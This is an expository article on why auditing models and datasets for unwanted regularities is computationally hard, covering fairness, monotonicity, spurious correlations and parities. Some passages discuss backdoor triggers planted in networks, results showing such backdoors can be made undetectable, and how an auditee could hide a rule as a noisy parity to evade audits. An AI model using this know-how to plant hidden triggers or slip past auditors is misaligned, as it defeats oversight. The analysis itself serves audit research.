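# Computational limits on auditing learned systems for unwanted regularities

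## What an audit has to search and when a search is infeasible

An audit of a learned system examines a dataset, or a model trained on one, and reports whether it contains an unwanted regularity. A regularity, or association, is a dependence between features of the data, or between a model's inputs and outputs. Most regularities are harmless, and many are the reason for training the model. A regularity is unwanted when a stated rule, law or specification forbids it. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, bears on auditing because there are usually far more possible regularities than anyone could check one at a time.

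Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor must establish that the model does not discriminate. The bank records 60 yes-or-no facts about each applicant: over fifty, self-employed, born abroad and so on. Under the auditor's rule, no group may have an approval rate more than five percentage points below that of equally creditworthy people outside it. The model fails if the auditor finds even one group that breaks this rule, say self-employed women over fifty, and anyone with the data can confirm the finding by recomputing the two rates. Checking a thousand groups without finding a violation is not enough to clear the model, because they are a tiny fraction of the groups that 60 facts can define.

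Let G be the class of groups under examination and h(g) the shortfall in group g's approval rate. An audit finds a violation if it shows that there exists a g in G with h(g) > 0.05, and it clears the model if it shows that h(g) ≤ 0.05 for all g in G. These statements are negations of each other, so a perfect method for deciding one decides both. A single group is enough to prove the first, whereas the second has to be justified for every group in G. A justified statement of the second kind is a certificate of absence, and it always refers to a particular class and size of effect. A bank cleared for every group definable from its 60 facts could still mistreat a group that only a 61st fact would pick out.

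An auditor earns such a certificate by exhaustive search, either checking every candidate in the class directly or using a method proved to miss none. Such a method can work even when there are too many candidates to list, though it can still take a great deal of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route planning. On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528. They raised this lower bound to the length of Helsgaun's route only in May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine. Proving that his route was the shortest possible had taken fourteen months from the day he found it. The June bound was already useful, and an auditor can aim for a similar partial result, such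 as a proof that no group's shortfall exceeds eight points, without settling whether any exceeds five.

### Too few samples, too many candidates, too little access

Audits fail for reasons that people tend to run together, and the remedies are different.

The limit may be statistical. Suppose the bank's records include only three applicants from some narrow group, and the bank refused all three. If it refuses 40 percent of applicants overall, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. Among a thousand groups of that size, about 64 would have all three applicants refused even if the bank treated everyone alike. Resolving this ambiguity requires more applicants rather than a faster computer. Theorists call the number of examples a task needs, regardless of computing time, its sample complexity.

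The limit may be computational. A description of a group can require, exclude or ignore each of the 60 facts, so there are 3⁶⁰ possible descriptions, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸. A machine that checks a billion descriptions a second would need about 1.3 trillion years to check them all. The auditor may already have every record the bank ever made, and more records would only slow down each check.

The limit may also be access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit applications and read the decisions, while one with white-box access can read the model's parameters and internal activity. If somebody has tampered with the model so that it approves any application whose ten-character reference code matches one secret string, that string is a trigger, a pattern that makes a model behave in a specified way whatever else the input contains. With 36 possible characters in each position, there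 are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ codes, so a million random test applications have roughly one chance in 3.7 billion of including the right one. The number of queries a task needs is called its query complexity. White-box access removes this obstacle because the parameters determine the model's answer to every possible query, but the auditor still has to compute those answers, which may well be a computational obstacle.

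### Growth, and the classes of hard problems

Searching 3⁶⁰ groups is hopeless more because of how the count grows with the number of facts than because of its size. If the auditor cares only about groups defined by exactly two facts, n facts give 2n(n − 1) groups, which is 7,080 for 60 facts and 28,560 for 120. Doubling the facts roughly quadruples the work. This growth is polynomial, meaning that it is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. If groups can be defined by any combination of facts, the count grows exponentially. Each additional fact triples it, and going from 60 to 120 facts squares it. Complexity theorists conventionally treat a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time. The convention is rough, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is useless in practice, but it has remained useful for sorting problems.

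The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this model mistreat some group in these records?" is in NP because the mistreated group itself serves as the proof. Co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Is this model fair to every group in these records?" is in co-NP because one mistreated group proves the "no". The definition of co-NP does not guarantee short proofs of "yes", and theorists believe that none exist in general for the hardest problems in the class. This conjecture, NP ≠ co-NP, is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it is the relevant one for anyone who hopes to give a regulator a short proof that a model is fair.

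Theorists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, which is a fast translation of every instance of a problem already believed hard into an instance of the new problem. The translation must go in this direction so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly.

In credit scoring, for example, regulators require monotonicity, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) reduces 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to this check. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list hold, where a clause holds if at least one of its three variables has the right value. The reduction uses networks of ReLU units, which output a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise.

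1. From a formula with n variables and m clauses, build a network with n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further units. On inputs of 0s and 1s, its output is the number of clauses that hold. A fractional input never scores higher than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to, so fractions offer no way to cheat.
2. Add a unit that subtracts m − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Call its output g. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, g is zero everywhere. If some assignment does, g equals 1 there.
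3. Add an input t between 0 and 1 to play the part of the risk factor, and let the score be g − t, or zero if that is negative.

If the formula has no solution, the score is zero for every applicant and never falls. If it has a solution, raising t from 0 to 1 at that solution drops the score from 1 to 0, which breaks the rule. The network is therefore monotone exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast monotonicity checker for arbitrary networks would also give a fast solver for 3-SAT, and hence for every problem in NP. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of only about 1,200 units.

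Checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning it is among the hardest problems in co-NP. Wurm places two other rules in the same class: counterfactual fairness, which requires that switching a protected attribute never changes the decision, and non-interference, which requires that the output not depend on inputs marked secret.

Detecting the secret reference code belongs to a higher complexity class. The bank's model has such a trigger if there exists a code such that, for all applications carrying it, the model approves. Because a "for all" now sits inside the "there exists", a proposed code is no longer easy to check. Even if an informant hands the auditor the code, the auditor still has to establish that it works on every application, which is itself a co-NP question. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ (Sigma-2), the next level of the polynomial hierarchy,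 in which each further switch between "there exists" and "for all" adds a level. Wurm proves that trigger detection in ReLU networks is Σ₂-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite alphabet, as the characters of a code do. Whether it is equally hard for triggers with continuously varying values is open. In practice, even a perfect tool for certifying a network's behaviour across a whole region of inputs could not determine whether a trigger exists in polynomially many calls, unless levels of the hierarchy that theorists believe to be distinct turn out to be the same.

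### Worst cases and typical cases

These are all worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a method that is fast and correct on every network, but the networks that defeat a given method may be unusual ones, such as those built clause by clause from a logic formula, which is not how banks build their models. Wurm notes that a Σ₂-complete problem may still have easy instances. Similarly, the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but a team found a provably optimal tour of 24,978 stops in Sweden.

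Auditing for group fairness shows the same split. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is intractable in the worst case for certain natural classes of groups, by relating it to agnostic learning (finding a rule nearly as accurate as the best in a class, even if no rule in the class fits perfectly). This is compatible with their report that heuristics work well on particular distributions of data. A heuristic can show that a mistreated group exists by finding one, but a search that finds none doesn't rule one out, however well the heuristic did on other data.

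So a developer cannot cite a worst-case theorem to show that a particular deployed model is beyond auditing. That would require an argument about the model itself, or at least about how it was produced. Average-case hardness comes closer, because it means that no efficient method succeeds on typical instances drawn from a specified distribution. Cryptography depends on it because a cipher must resist attack for typical keys. Wurm contrasts the Σ₂ theorem with a result of this type by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one. Their result covers networks produced by a particular planting procedure and does not address the worst case, and neither theorem implies the other.

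The hard instances may not be isolated, though. Wurm also describes work by Soltanalian, who added small random noise to every weight and bias of a network before asking the verifier to decide exactly whether the network meets its specification. If hard instances were isolated, the noise should usually move the network away from them. Soltanalian proved that even with the noise, no verifier that is always correct runs in expected polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This result allows an adversary to choose the starting network, so it doesn't establish that networks trained on loan data are hard to verify. Researchers in meta-complexity study how often hard problems are actually hard, and Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) traces that work.

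### What depends on P versus NP

The hardness results also depend on a more basic assumption, that P does not equal NP. If the two were equal, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and monotonicity checks and trigger detection would have polynomial-time methods. Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* on December 3, 2026 that the question was still open. Most researchers expect the classes to differ. The statistical and access limits would remain either way, because the answer would not enlarge a sample of three refused applicants or give an auditor more access than the queries a bank permits.

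In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Up to a polynomial factor, the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so the running time is below exponential but still far above polynomial. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported that the news lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that it rose to 96 when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November.

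Because the monotonicity reduction produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's, the refuted hypothesis would have implied that checking monotonicity takes exponential time in the worst case. That may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out for consequences of the hypothesis generally, but the hypothesis no longer supports it. The check is still NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, not that the check takes exponential time. The faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem are no faster than before, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many new variables. The algorithm would speed up an audit only if the audit could be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables.

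### Ways around an infeasible search

When a search is infeasible, an auditor can restrict the class being searched. If groups are limited to one or two facts, the bank's 60 facts yield 7,200 candidates, which a laptop can check in moments, but the certificate covers only those groups. The bank can also restrict the model. If it uses an architecture that is monotone by construction, the auditor doesn't need to search for violations of monotonicity.

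An auditor can also assume something about the data, for example that applicants' features follow a known distribution. Such an assumption can make a fast method provably correct where no fast method is correct in general. The certificate then depends on the assumption, so someone must justify the assumption as well.

The remaining option is to change the requirement. An auditor can accept a bound instead of an exact answer, accept an estimate instead of a proof, or require the developer to supply the evidence. For example, it is far easier to confirm that the secret code gets at least 99 percent of applications approved than to confirm that it gets all of them approved. If the true rate were below 99 percent, the chance that 500 random applications carrying the code would all be approved would be less than 1 in 100. Finding the code is still as hard as before. A more sensible requirement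 can also be harder to check. Exact non-interference is close to useless for a trained model, because a network will fail it if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin too small to matter. Practitioners want a guarantee that the output does not depend appreciably on the secret, and Wurm places that version one level higher in the hierarchy.

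## Searching a dataset for every association

Suppose the bank from the previous section buys data on its applicants' purchases, browsing and phone use, until each row of its records holds 100,000 yes-or-no variables. The auditor wants to know whether any of these variables are associated in a way the rules forbid, such as a set of innocent-looking purchases that reveals an applicant's religion. A k-way association is a dependence among k variables taken together. A collection of n variables has n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k! sets of size k, which is close to nᵏ/k! when n is large. The auditor's machine tests each set once, at a rate of a trillion sets a second.

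| Variables per set | Sets among 100,000 variables | Time at a trillion tests a second | Time if every test reads 10,000 rows, at a trillion reads a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 5 milliseconds | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 minutes | 19 days |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 48 days | 1,300 years |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10²² | 2,600 years | 26 million years |

Each step down the table multiplies the work by at least 20,000, so faster hardware helps very little. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the five-way sets in under three years but would need 44,000 years for the six-way sets.

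The last column is there because each test takes many steps. A test has to count how many applicants have each of the 2ᵏ possible patterns of yes and no, which takes longer the more applicants there are. Packing 64 answers into one machine word makes this at most 64 times faster. The amount of data is also a limit, however fast the machine. Fourteen variables have 16,384 patterns, so with 10,000 applicants, thousands of patterns have nobody in them.

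### Pruning

Retailers have long wanted to know which products customers buy together. Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant's 1994 Apriori algorithm finds every combination that occurs in at least a chosen share of a dataset's rows, say 1 percent, without checking most candidates. It can skip them because a combination can't occur in more rows than any part of it does.

1. Count each variable and keep those with a "yes" in at least 1 percent of rows.
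2. Form pairs from the survivors, count them, and keep the pairs that reach 1 percent.
3. Form a triple only if all three of its pairs survived, count it, and carry on to larger sets until nothing survives.

If 1,000 of the bank's variables remain after the first pass, the machine has at most 41 billion four-way sets to test instead of 4.2 × 10¹⁸, and it can test them in a twentieth of a second. The search is still exhaustive, because every set it skips provably falls below the threshold. The auditor can then easily compute the refusal rate for each combination on the resulting list.

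Apriori is impractical on some datasets. If 40 variables are all "yes" together in 1 percent of rows, then so are all of their subsets, about 1.1 trillion of them, and Apriori counts every one. Later methods save work by reporting only the largest combinations, but no pruning rule can be fast on every dataset unless P = NP. To see why, draw the rows and the variables as two sets of points and link each row to the variables that are "yes" in it. Some k variables are all "yes" in the same k rows exactly when the drawing contains k points on each side with every link between them present, and deciding whether it does is a standard NP-complete problem.

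More often, Apriori has nothing to prune. If every variable is "yes" for half the applicants, independently of the rest, a six-way combination occurs in 1 row in 64, which is above the 1 percent threshold. Apriori would then have to count all the six-way sets, which would take 44 million years. Lowering the threshold to catch rare combinations has the same effect. A frequent combination also doesn't necessarily show an association, because two common variables often occur together even when they are unrelated.

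### One correlated pair among random ones

The light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988, concerns variables that are "yes" half the time. Given n bulbs that blink on and off at random, all independently except for two that tend to blink together, the task is to find those two. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (Alman, 2018) defines the input as n vectors of d entries, each 1 or −1, all uniformly random except for a planted pair whose inner product is at least ρd. With ρ = 0.2, the two vectors agree in at least 60 percent of their entries.

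The search needs very few rows. For n variables, some constant multiple of log n is enough, where the constant grows as ρ shrinks. Sixteen rows are too few for 100,000 binary variables, because they allow only 65,536 different columns and some unrelated variables must therefore have identical ones. Since so few rows are enough, the open question is how much time the search takes. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps.

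Hashing methods do better by sorting variables into buckets according to their values on a few rows, since correlated variables tend to land in the same bucket. The best of them, by Dubiner, takes about n^(2/(1+ρ)) steps. The exponent is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.82 at ρ = 0.1, and it approaches 2 for the weak correlations that an auditor would most need help finding. In 2012 Gregory Valiant found an algorithm whose exponent does not depend on ρ. It takes n^((5−ω)/(4−ω)) steps for any fixed ρ, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is the smallest power such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps. With the bounds on ω known at the time, that came to n^1.615. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen lowered the exponent to 2ω/3, or 1.582, in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015).

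Alman's version reaches the same exponent and is easier to follow. It splits the 100,000 variables into about 2,150 groups of about 46 and checks each group by brute force in case it contains both members of the planted pair. It then gives every variable a random sign and condenses each group into one long vector, chosen so that the inner product of two group vectors equals the signed sum, over all 46 × 46 pairs between the groups, of each pair's inner product raised to some power r. Raising to a power widens the gap between the planted pair and the chance pairs. If the planted pair is five times as correlated, its term is 125 times as large after cubing. The random signs make the chance terms mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like the square root of their number. For a large enough r, the planted pair's term exceeds the sum of the chance terms. A single matrix multiplication compares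 every group with every other, and after a few repetitions with fresh signs, the auditor searches the two groups that stand out by brute force.

The exponent dropped again in 2026 because the upper bound on ω did. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, down from the previous best bound of 2.371177. That proof did not construct an algorithm and assumed exact arithmetic on complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit method for integer matrices, the kind the light bulb algorithm multiplies, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the bound to every field. Putting 9/4 into the two formulas gives exponents of 1.571 for Gregory Valiant's algorithm and 1.5 for its successors.

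The exponent may not be able to drop below 1.5 by this route. In November OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reported. According to the Russian outlet iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The computer-checked version of the proof covers only methods that never divide. If the full proof also holds, the formula 2ω/3 can't give less than 1.5. Before November, researchers could hope for ω = 2, which would have given a light bulb exponent of 4/3 (Alman and Zhang, 2023, *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*). None of this proves that the light bulb problem itself needs n^1.5 steps. The only lower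 bound Alman and Zhang give is the time to read the input, and they show that faster operations can replace matrix multiplication even if they drop some terms and get others wrong, since the aim is only to spot one large entry.

For the bank's auditor, these exponents are mostly theoretical. Pass calls the new multiplication algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. Practical algorithms need small building blocks, and with 2 × 2 blocks Alman and Zhang improved the exponent from 1.872 to 1.797. For 100,000 variables, that means about a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, instead of 5 billion pair checks, but checking every pair takes only 5 milliseconds. The method becomes interesting when each "bulb" is itself a combination of variables.

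### Patterns that leave no trace in smaller sets

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant exactly when an odd number of three particular variables are "yes". If each variable is an independent coin flip, knowing any two of them reveals nothing about the decision, because whichever one is missing makes the total odd half the time. The association appears only when the auditor looks at all three together. This kind of rule is called a parity. In a parity of k variables, no set of k − 1 or fewer of them is associated with the decision, so a search that works by extending promising small sets has no evidence to lead it to these variables.

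If the decisions follow a parity exactly, the auditor can nevertheless find it easily by solving a system of linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. Solving for 100,000 unknowns takes at most about 10¹⁵ steps, or 17 minutes on the auditor's machine. If the bank flips one decision in ten at random, the equations contradict each other and this method fails. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the fastest known algorithm for noisy parities of any size is one that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. Its running time on d variables is 2^O(d/log d), and d/log d is about 6,000 when d = 100,000.

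More data would not help much, because the main obstacle is computation. If the decisions follow a noisy parity on five variables and the dataset has only 300 applicants, the correct set of five predicts about 270 of the 300 decisions. The chance that any of the 8 × 10²² wrong sets predicts even 255 is less than one in a billion. So 300 applicants are almost certainly enough to identify the correct set, but trying every set takes 2,600 years.

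Working from summary statistics doesn't help either. In the statistical query model, an algorithm receives only estimated averages over the data, not individual rows. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that finding a parity on k of d variables in this model takes on the order of dᵏ queries. An auditor who asks the bank only for rates and correlations therefore can't do substantially better than asking about every set of k variables.

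An auditor with access to the rows can search faster by using the light bulb algorithm. The auditor codes "yes" as −1 and "no" as 1, so that a parity becomes a product. To find a noisy parity on four variables, the auditor makes a column for the product of every two variables, then a second set of columns in which each product is also multiplied by the decision. The first-set column for two of the hidden variables agrees with the second-set column for the other two in 90 percent of rows, while unrelated columns agree in about half. Finding that pair is a light bulb problem with 5 billion bulbs. At exponent 1.5, it takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ steps, or six minutes instead of 48 days, though this ignores constant factors that can't be ignored in practice. For k variables, the number of steps is about n^(0.75k), down from n^(0.79k) before 2026.

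The saving is a fraction of the exponent, and researchers suspect that no method can save much more. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. For parities of unrestricted size, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relies on the usual assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a randomly chosen parity with constant probability. This is an average-case assumption about uniformly random data, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), theorists conjecture that the problem stays hard even at a noise rate of order (log n)²/n, which for the bank is a few wrong decisions in every thousand.

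The mathematical results of 2026 have affected these bounds only through ω. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release, including matrix multiplication but not noisy parity.

Ordinary discrimination rarely takes the form of a parity. Suppose the bank adds 40 percentage points to the refusal rate of applicants who answer "yes" to all of five variables, each a coin flip. One in 16 of those who answer "yes" to the first variable also answer "yes" to the other four, so the first variable alone shows a difference of 2.5 points. With about 40,000 applicants, that difference would stand out among 100,000 variables, and the auditor could then test combinations that include the first variable. Someone who wanted to hide a rule from this kind of search would choose a parity.

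### Five million false findings

Even a complete search can report associations that don't exist. Suppose that none of the 100,000 variables is related to any other, and the auditor reports every pair with p below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than once in a thousand tries. The 5 billion pairs would then produce about 5 million reports, all false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, sets the threshold for each test by dividing the acceptable probability of making any false report by the number of tests. For a 5 percent risk over 5 billion pairs, the threshold is 0.05/(5 × 10⁹), or 10⁻¹¹. For triples it is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and for five-way sets 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

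Meeting these thresholds takes surprisingly little data. In a sample of N rows, chance correlations between unrelated variables have a typical size of 1/√N. A correlation must be 3.3 times that size to pass p < 0.001, 6.8 times to pass the threshold for pairs, and 10.3 times to pass the threshold for five-way sets. An auditor who goes from pairs to five-way sets runs 17 trillion times as many tests but needs only about 2.3 times as many rows to detect a correlation of the same size.

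Certifying that no correlation exceeds a given size takes more than a clean list, though. With 10,000 rows, the largest of 5 billion sample correlations is about 0.064 even if every true correlation is zero. After allowing a margin of 0.068 for sampling error, the auditor can certify only that no pair has a true correlation above roughly 0.13. Lowering that bound to 0.05 takes about 70,000 rows.

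An alternative is to retest the findings on fresh data. Retesting the 5 million reports on new applicants at p < 0.001 leaves about 5,000, and a third batch leaves 5. Fan, Han and Liu note in *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (2014) that guarding against even one false discovery is no longer suitable in genomics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. Researchers there instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. An auditor who plans to investigate every report by hand could accept one false report in twenty, but a regulator about to fine the bank probably could not.

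All of this assumes that the rows are independent draws, as different applicants roughly are. If the rows are successive months, two unrelated series that both happen to rise will correlate strongly, and the p-value is meaningless. In *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) simulated unrelated series of varying roughness and found that false correlations were far more common between smooth, simple ones. They recommend first checking that each series' statistical properties don't change over time, and then being very suspicious of a high correlation between two series that compress easily.

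### The largest correlation that chance produces

The problem is worse when an auditor lets software pick the best combination of variables, because the software has in effect tried every combination. Fan, Han and Liu simulated 60 observations of 800 unrelated variables, then of 6,400, running each simulation a thousand times. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other rose with the number of variables. With 6,400 variables, the best weighted combination of four unrelated variables was practically indistinguishable from the first variable.

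Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large such chance correlations should be. They define the maximum spurious correlation R(s, p) as the highest sample correlation between pure noise and any weighted combination of s out of p variables, given n observations. If the variables are uncorrelated with each other, and n is large compared with s and log p, then nR² behaves like the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal draws. Correlations among real variables change this distribution in a way that depends on unknown quantities, so they estimate it from the data with a bootstrap, recomputing the maximum over many random perturbations of the sample. A fitted combination deserves attention only if its correlation exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of that distribution.

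Their example uses gene activity in 90 people, with 47,292 measurements for each. They tried to predict the activity of one gene from the rest. A standard selection method picked 25 of the measurements, and the resulting prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's actual activity. Noise alone can produce a correlation this high. The best of 47,292 columns of independent noise explains about 19 percent of the variation across 90 people. Repeatedly adding the column that best explains the remaining variation, until 25 are chosen, leaves less than 1 percent unexplained, for a correlation above 0.99. Real gene measurements are correlated with each other, so the correlation expected by chance is somewhat lower, and the bootstrap is needed to estimate it.

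### Must large datasets contain patterns?

In 2016 Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo raised a more radical objection, that any large enough dataset must contain patterns, even if it is random, so finding them proves little. They drew on Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. In its smallest example, any six people must include either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Each person either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose one person knows three others. If any two of those three know each other, they and the first person make a trio of acquaintances. If no two do, the three are all strangers. The same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. Ramsey's theorem extends this to groups of any size m, so a dataset with enough variables must contain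 m variables whose pairs are either all correlated or all uncorrelated.

The theorem is true, but it guarantees very little for a dataset of realistic size. The number of variables needed to guarantee a uniform set of size m lies between 2^(m/2) and 4^m. The bank's 100,000 variables are enough to force a uniform set of 10 variables but not one of 34. Forcing a set of 100 would take more than 10¹⁵ variables. If the marks go on triples instead of pairs, forcing a uniform set of even 20 takes more than 10¹⁷ variables. The uniform set may well be one in which no two variables are correlated, which would not alarm an auditor. The 5 million false findings, by contrast, arise in a dataset of ordinary size and do not depend on Ramsey theory.

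Pawliuk and Waddell (2018), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, took up Calude's question with real data. They used a theorem by Goodman: if every pair of points gets one of two marks and there are many points, at least about a quarter of all triples must be uniform, meaning that all three pairs have the same mark. For the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984, they marked two members as alike if they differed on at most t of 16 votes. With t = 5, 59 percent of triples were uniform. The lowest share was 27.1 percent, at t = 9, against a forced minimum of 24.8 percent. They call anything above the minimum potentially meaningful, which is too generous. If a fifth of all pairs are marked alike at random, 0.2³ + 0.8³, or 52 percent, of triples are uniform. The right comparison is with random marks in the same proportions. When the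 two marks are equally likely, chance makes a quarter of triples uniform, which is about the same as the forced minimum.

Calude and Longo's warning also doesn't distinguish between adding variables and adding rows. Adding variables increases the number of chance correlations, whereas adding rows makes them weaker, since their typical size is 1/√N for N rows. There is also no reason to expect a pattern guaranteed by the dataset's size alone to involve the same variables in next year's applicants, so testing on held-out data filters it out as it does other chance patterns.

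Held-out data can't filter out a correlation that is real but irrelevant. Fan, Han and Liu compare a chance correlation to two strangers who look alike, and a real but irrelevant one to bumping into an acquaintance in a big city. In data on 148 prostate cancer samples, they modeled one gene's activity using 12,718 others and checked whether the leftover error still correlated with any of them. They then shuffled the rows, which breaks every real link and keeps everything else, to see what correlations chance would produce. The unshuffled data had visibly more strong correlations. The extra correlations would reappear in a new sample, and someone would still have to decide whether a rule forbids them.

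### Every regularity a program could test for

So far the auditor has had to say what kind of association to look for. An auditor might instead want one procedure that detects every regularity any program could test for, such as a prime number in every fifth row. Zenil (2013) argues in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* that no such procedure exists.

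The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose a program could list tests T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which always finishes with a yes or no, and suppose the list included every computable regularity. All possible datasets can also be listed, as D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. A new test could then run Tᵢ on each dataset Dᵢ and return the opposite answer. This test is computable, because the list is computable and every test on it finishes. But it disagrees with each Tᵢ on Dᵢ, so it is a computable regularity missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption. Listing all programs instead doesn't solve the problem, because many programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them and remove them.

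The result matters less than it first appears to for an auditor with a single dataset, because it concerns the infinitely many possible datasets. Zenil points out that a single piece of data has only finitely many possible patterns, so a machine could in principle check any finite class of them. The obstacle is how long this would take, as shown in the table at the start of this section.

One version does apply to a single table. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, and data with a substantial computable pattern have a program much shorter than themselves. Finding such a program proves that a pattern exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is none, because no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general. Ordinary statistics can miss even a simple pattern. A few lines of code generate the digits of π, which pass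 for random as far as anyone can tell. Most data have no short description. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are too few short programs. Yet Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds some fixed level, so no one can certify that a large table contains no pattern of any kind.

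### What can be searched completely

An auditor can still certify a great deal about a named class of associations. On the bank's 100,000 variables, a complete search of pairs and triples is feasible even after allowing for the number of rows, and four-way sets are feasible with a lot of computing power if each test takes little enough computation. At a trillion tests a second, the auditor could spend a year and cover every five-way set among 20,000 variables, every ten-way set among 400, or every subset of 64. Apriori can add combinations of any size that are common enough, provided there are not too many of them. In each case the auditor has to state in the certificate the smallest effect that the number of rows could have revealed.

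Past those sizes, the auditor needs an assumption, and the natural one is that any forbidden association leaves a trace of some minimum strength in a pair or triple of its variables. A complete search of small sets would then find it. This assumption is often reasonable for harm that nobody designed. It is a poor one for a bank that knows how the auditor works, because the bank could use a noisy parity on ten variables, which passes every check on nine or fewer variables.

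## Auditing a classifier for mistreated subgroups

In the 1970s five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over layoffs in St. Louis. The union contract required GM to lay off its most recent hires first, and the women charged that this perpetuated the effects of past discrimination, as Circuit Judge Bright wrote in the appeals opinion. Before 1970 GM had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, according to the statement of facts in vLex's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. The trial court considered race and sex separately, and because GM had hired white women and Black men, neither comparison supported the plaintiffs' case. The court refused to recognize Black women as a class of their own because it feared the creation of many new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a passage that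 the Women's History Network quotes. In 1977 the appeals court upheld part of the ruling, for reasons the trial court had not addressed, and sent the rest back to the trial court.

The court was right about the number of combinations, but checking race and sex separately can miss the worst possible treatment of one of them. Suppose an employer receives 50 applications from each of four groups:

| Hired | Women | Men | Total |
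|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

An employer can hire half of the Black applicants, half of the white applicants, half of the women and half of the men, but no Black women. The decision is a parity of race and gender, so neither one predicts it alone. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu open *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with this pattern, and they found that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

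The harm to a group g is measured as α(g) × β(g), where α(g) is the group's share of all applicants and β(g) is the absolute difference between its hiring rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness at level γ if this product is at most γ for every group in a declared class. Suppose Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their hiring rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, while women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole are each hired at the overall rate. The product is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women and zero for the two larger groups.

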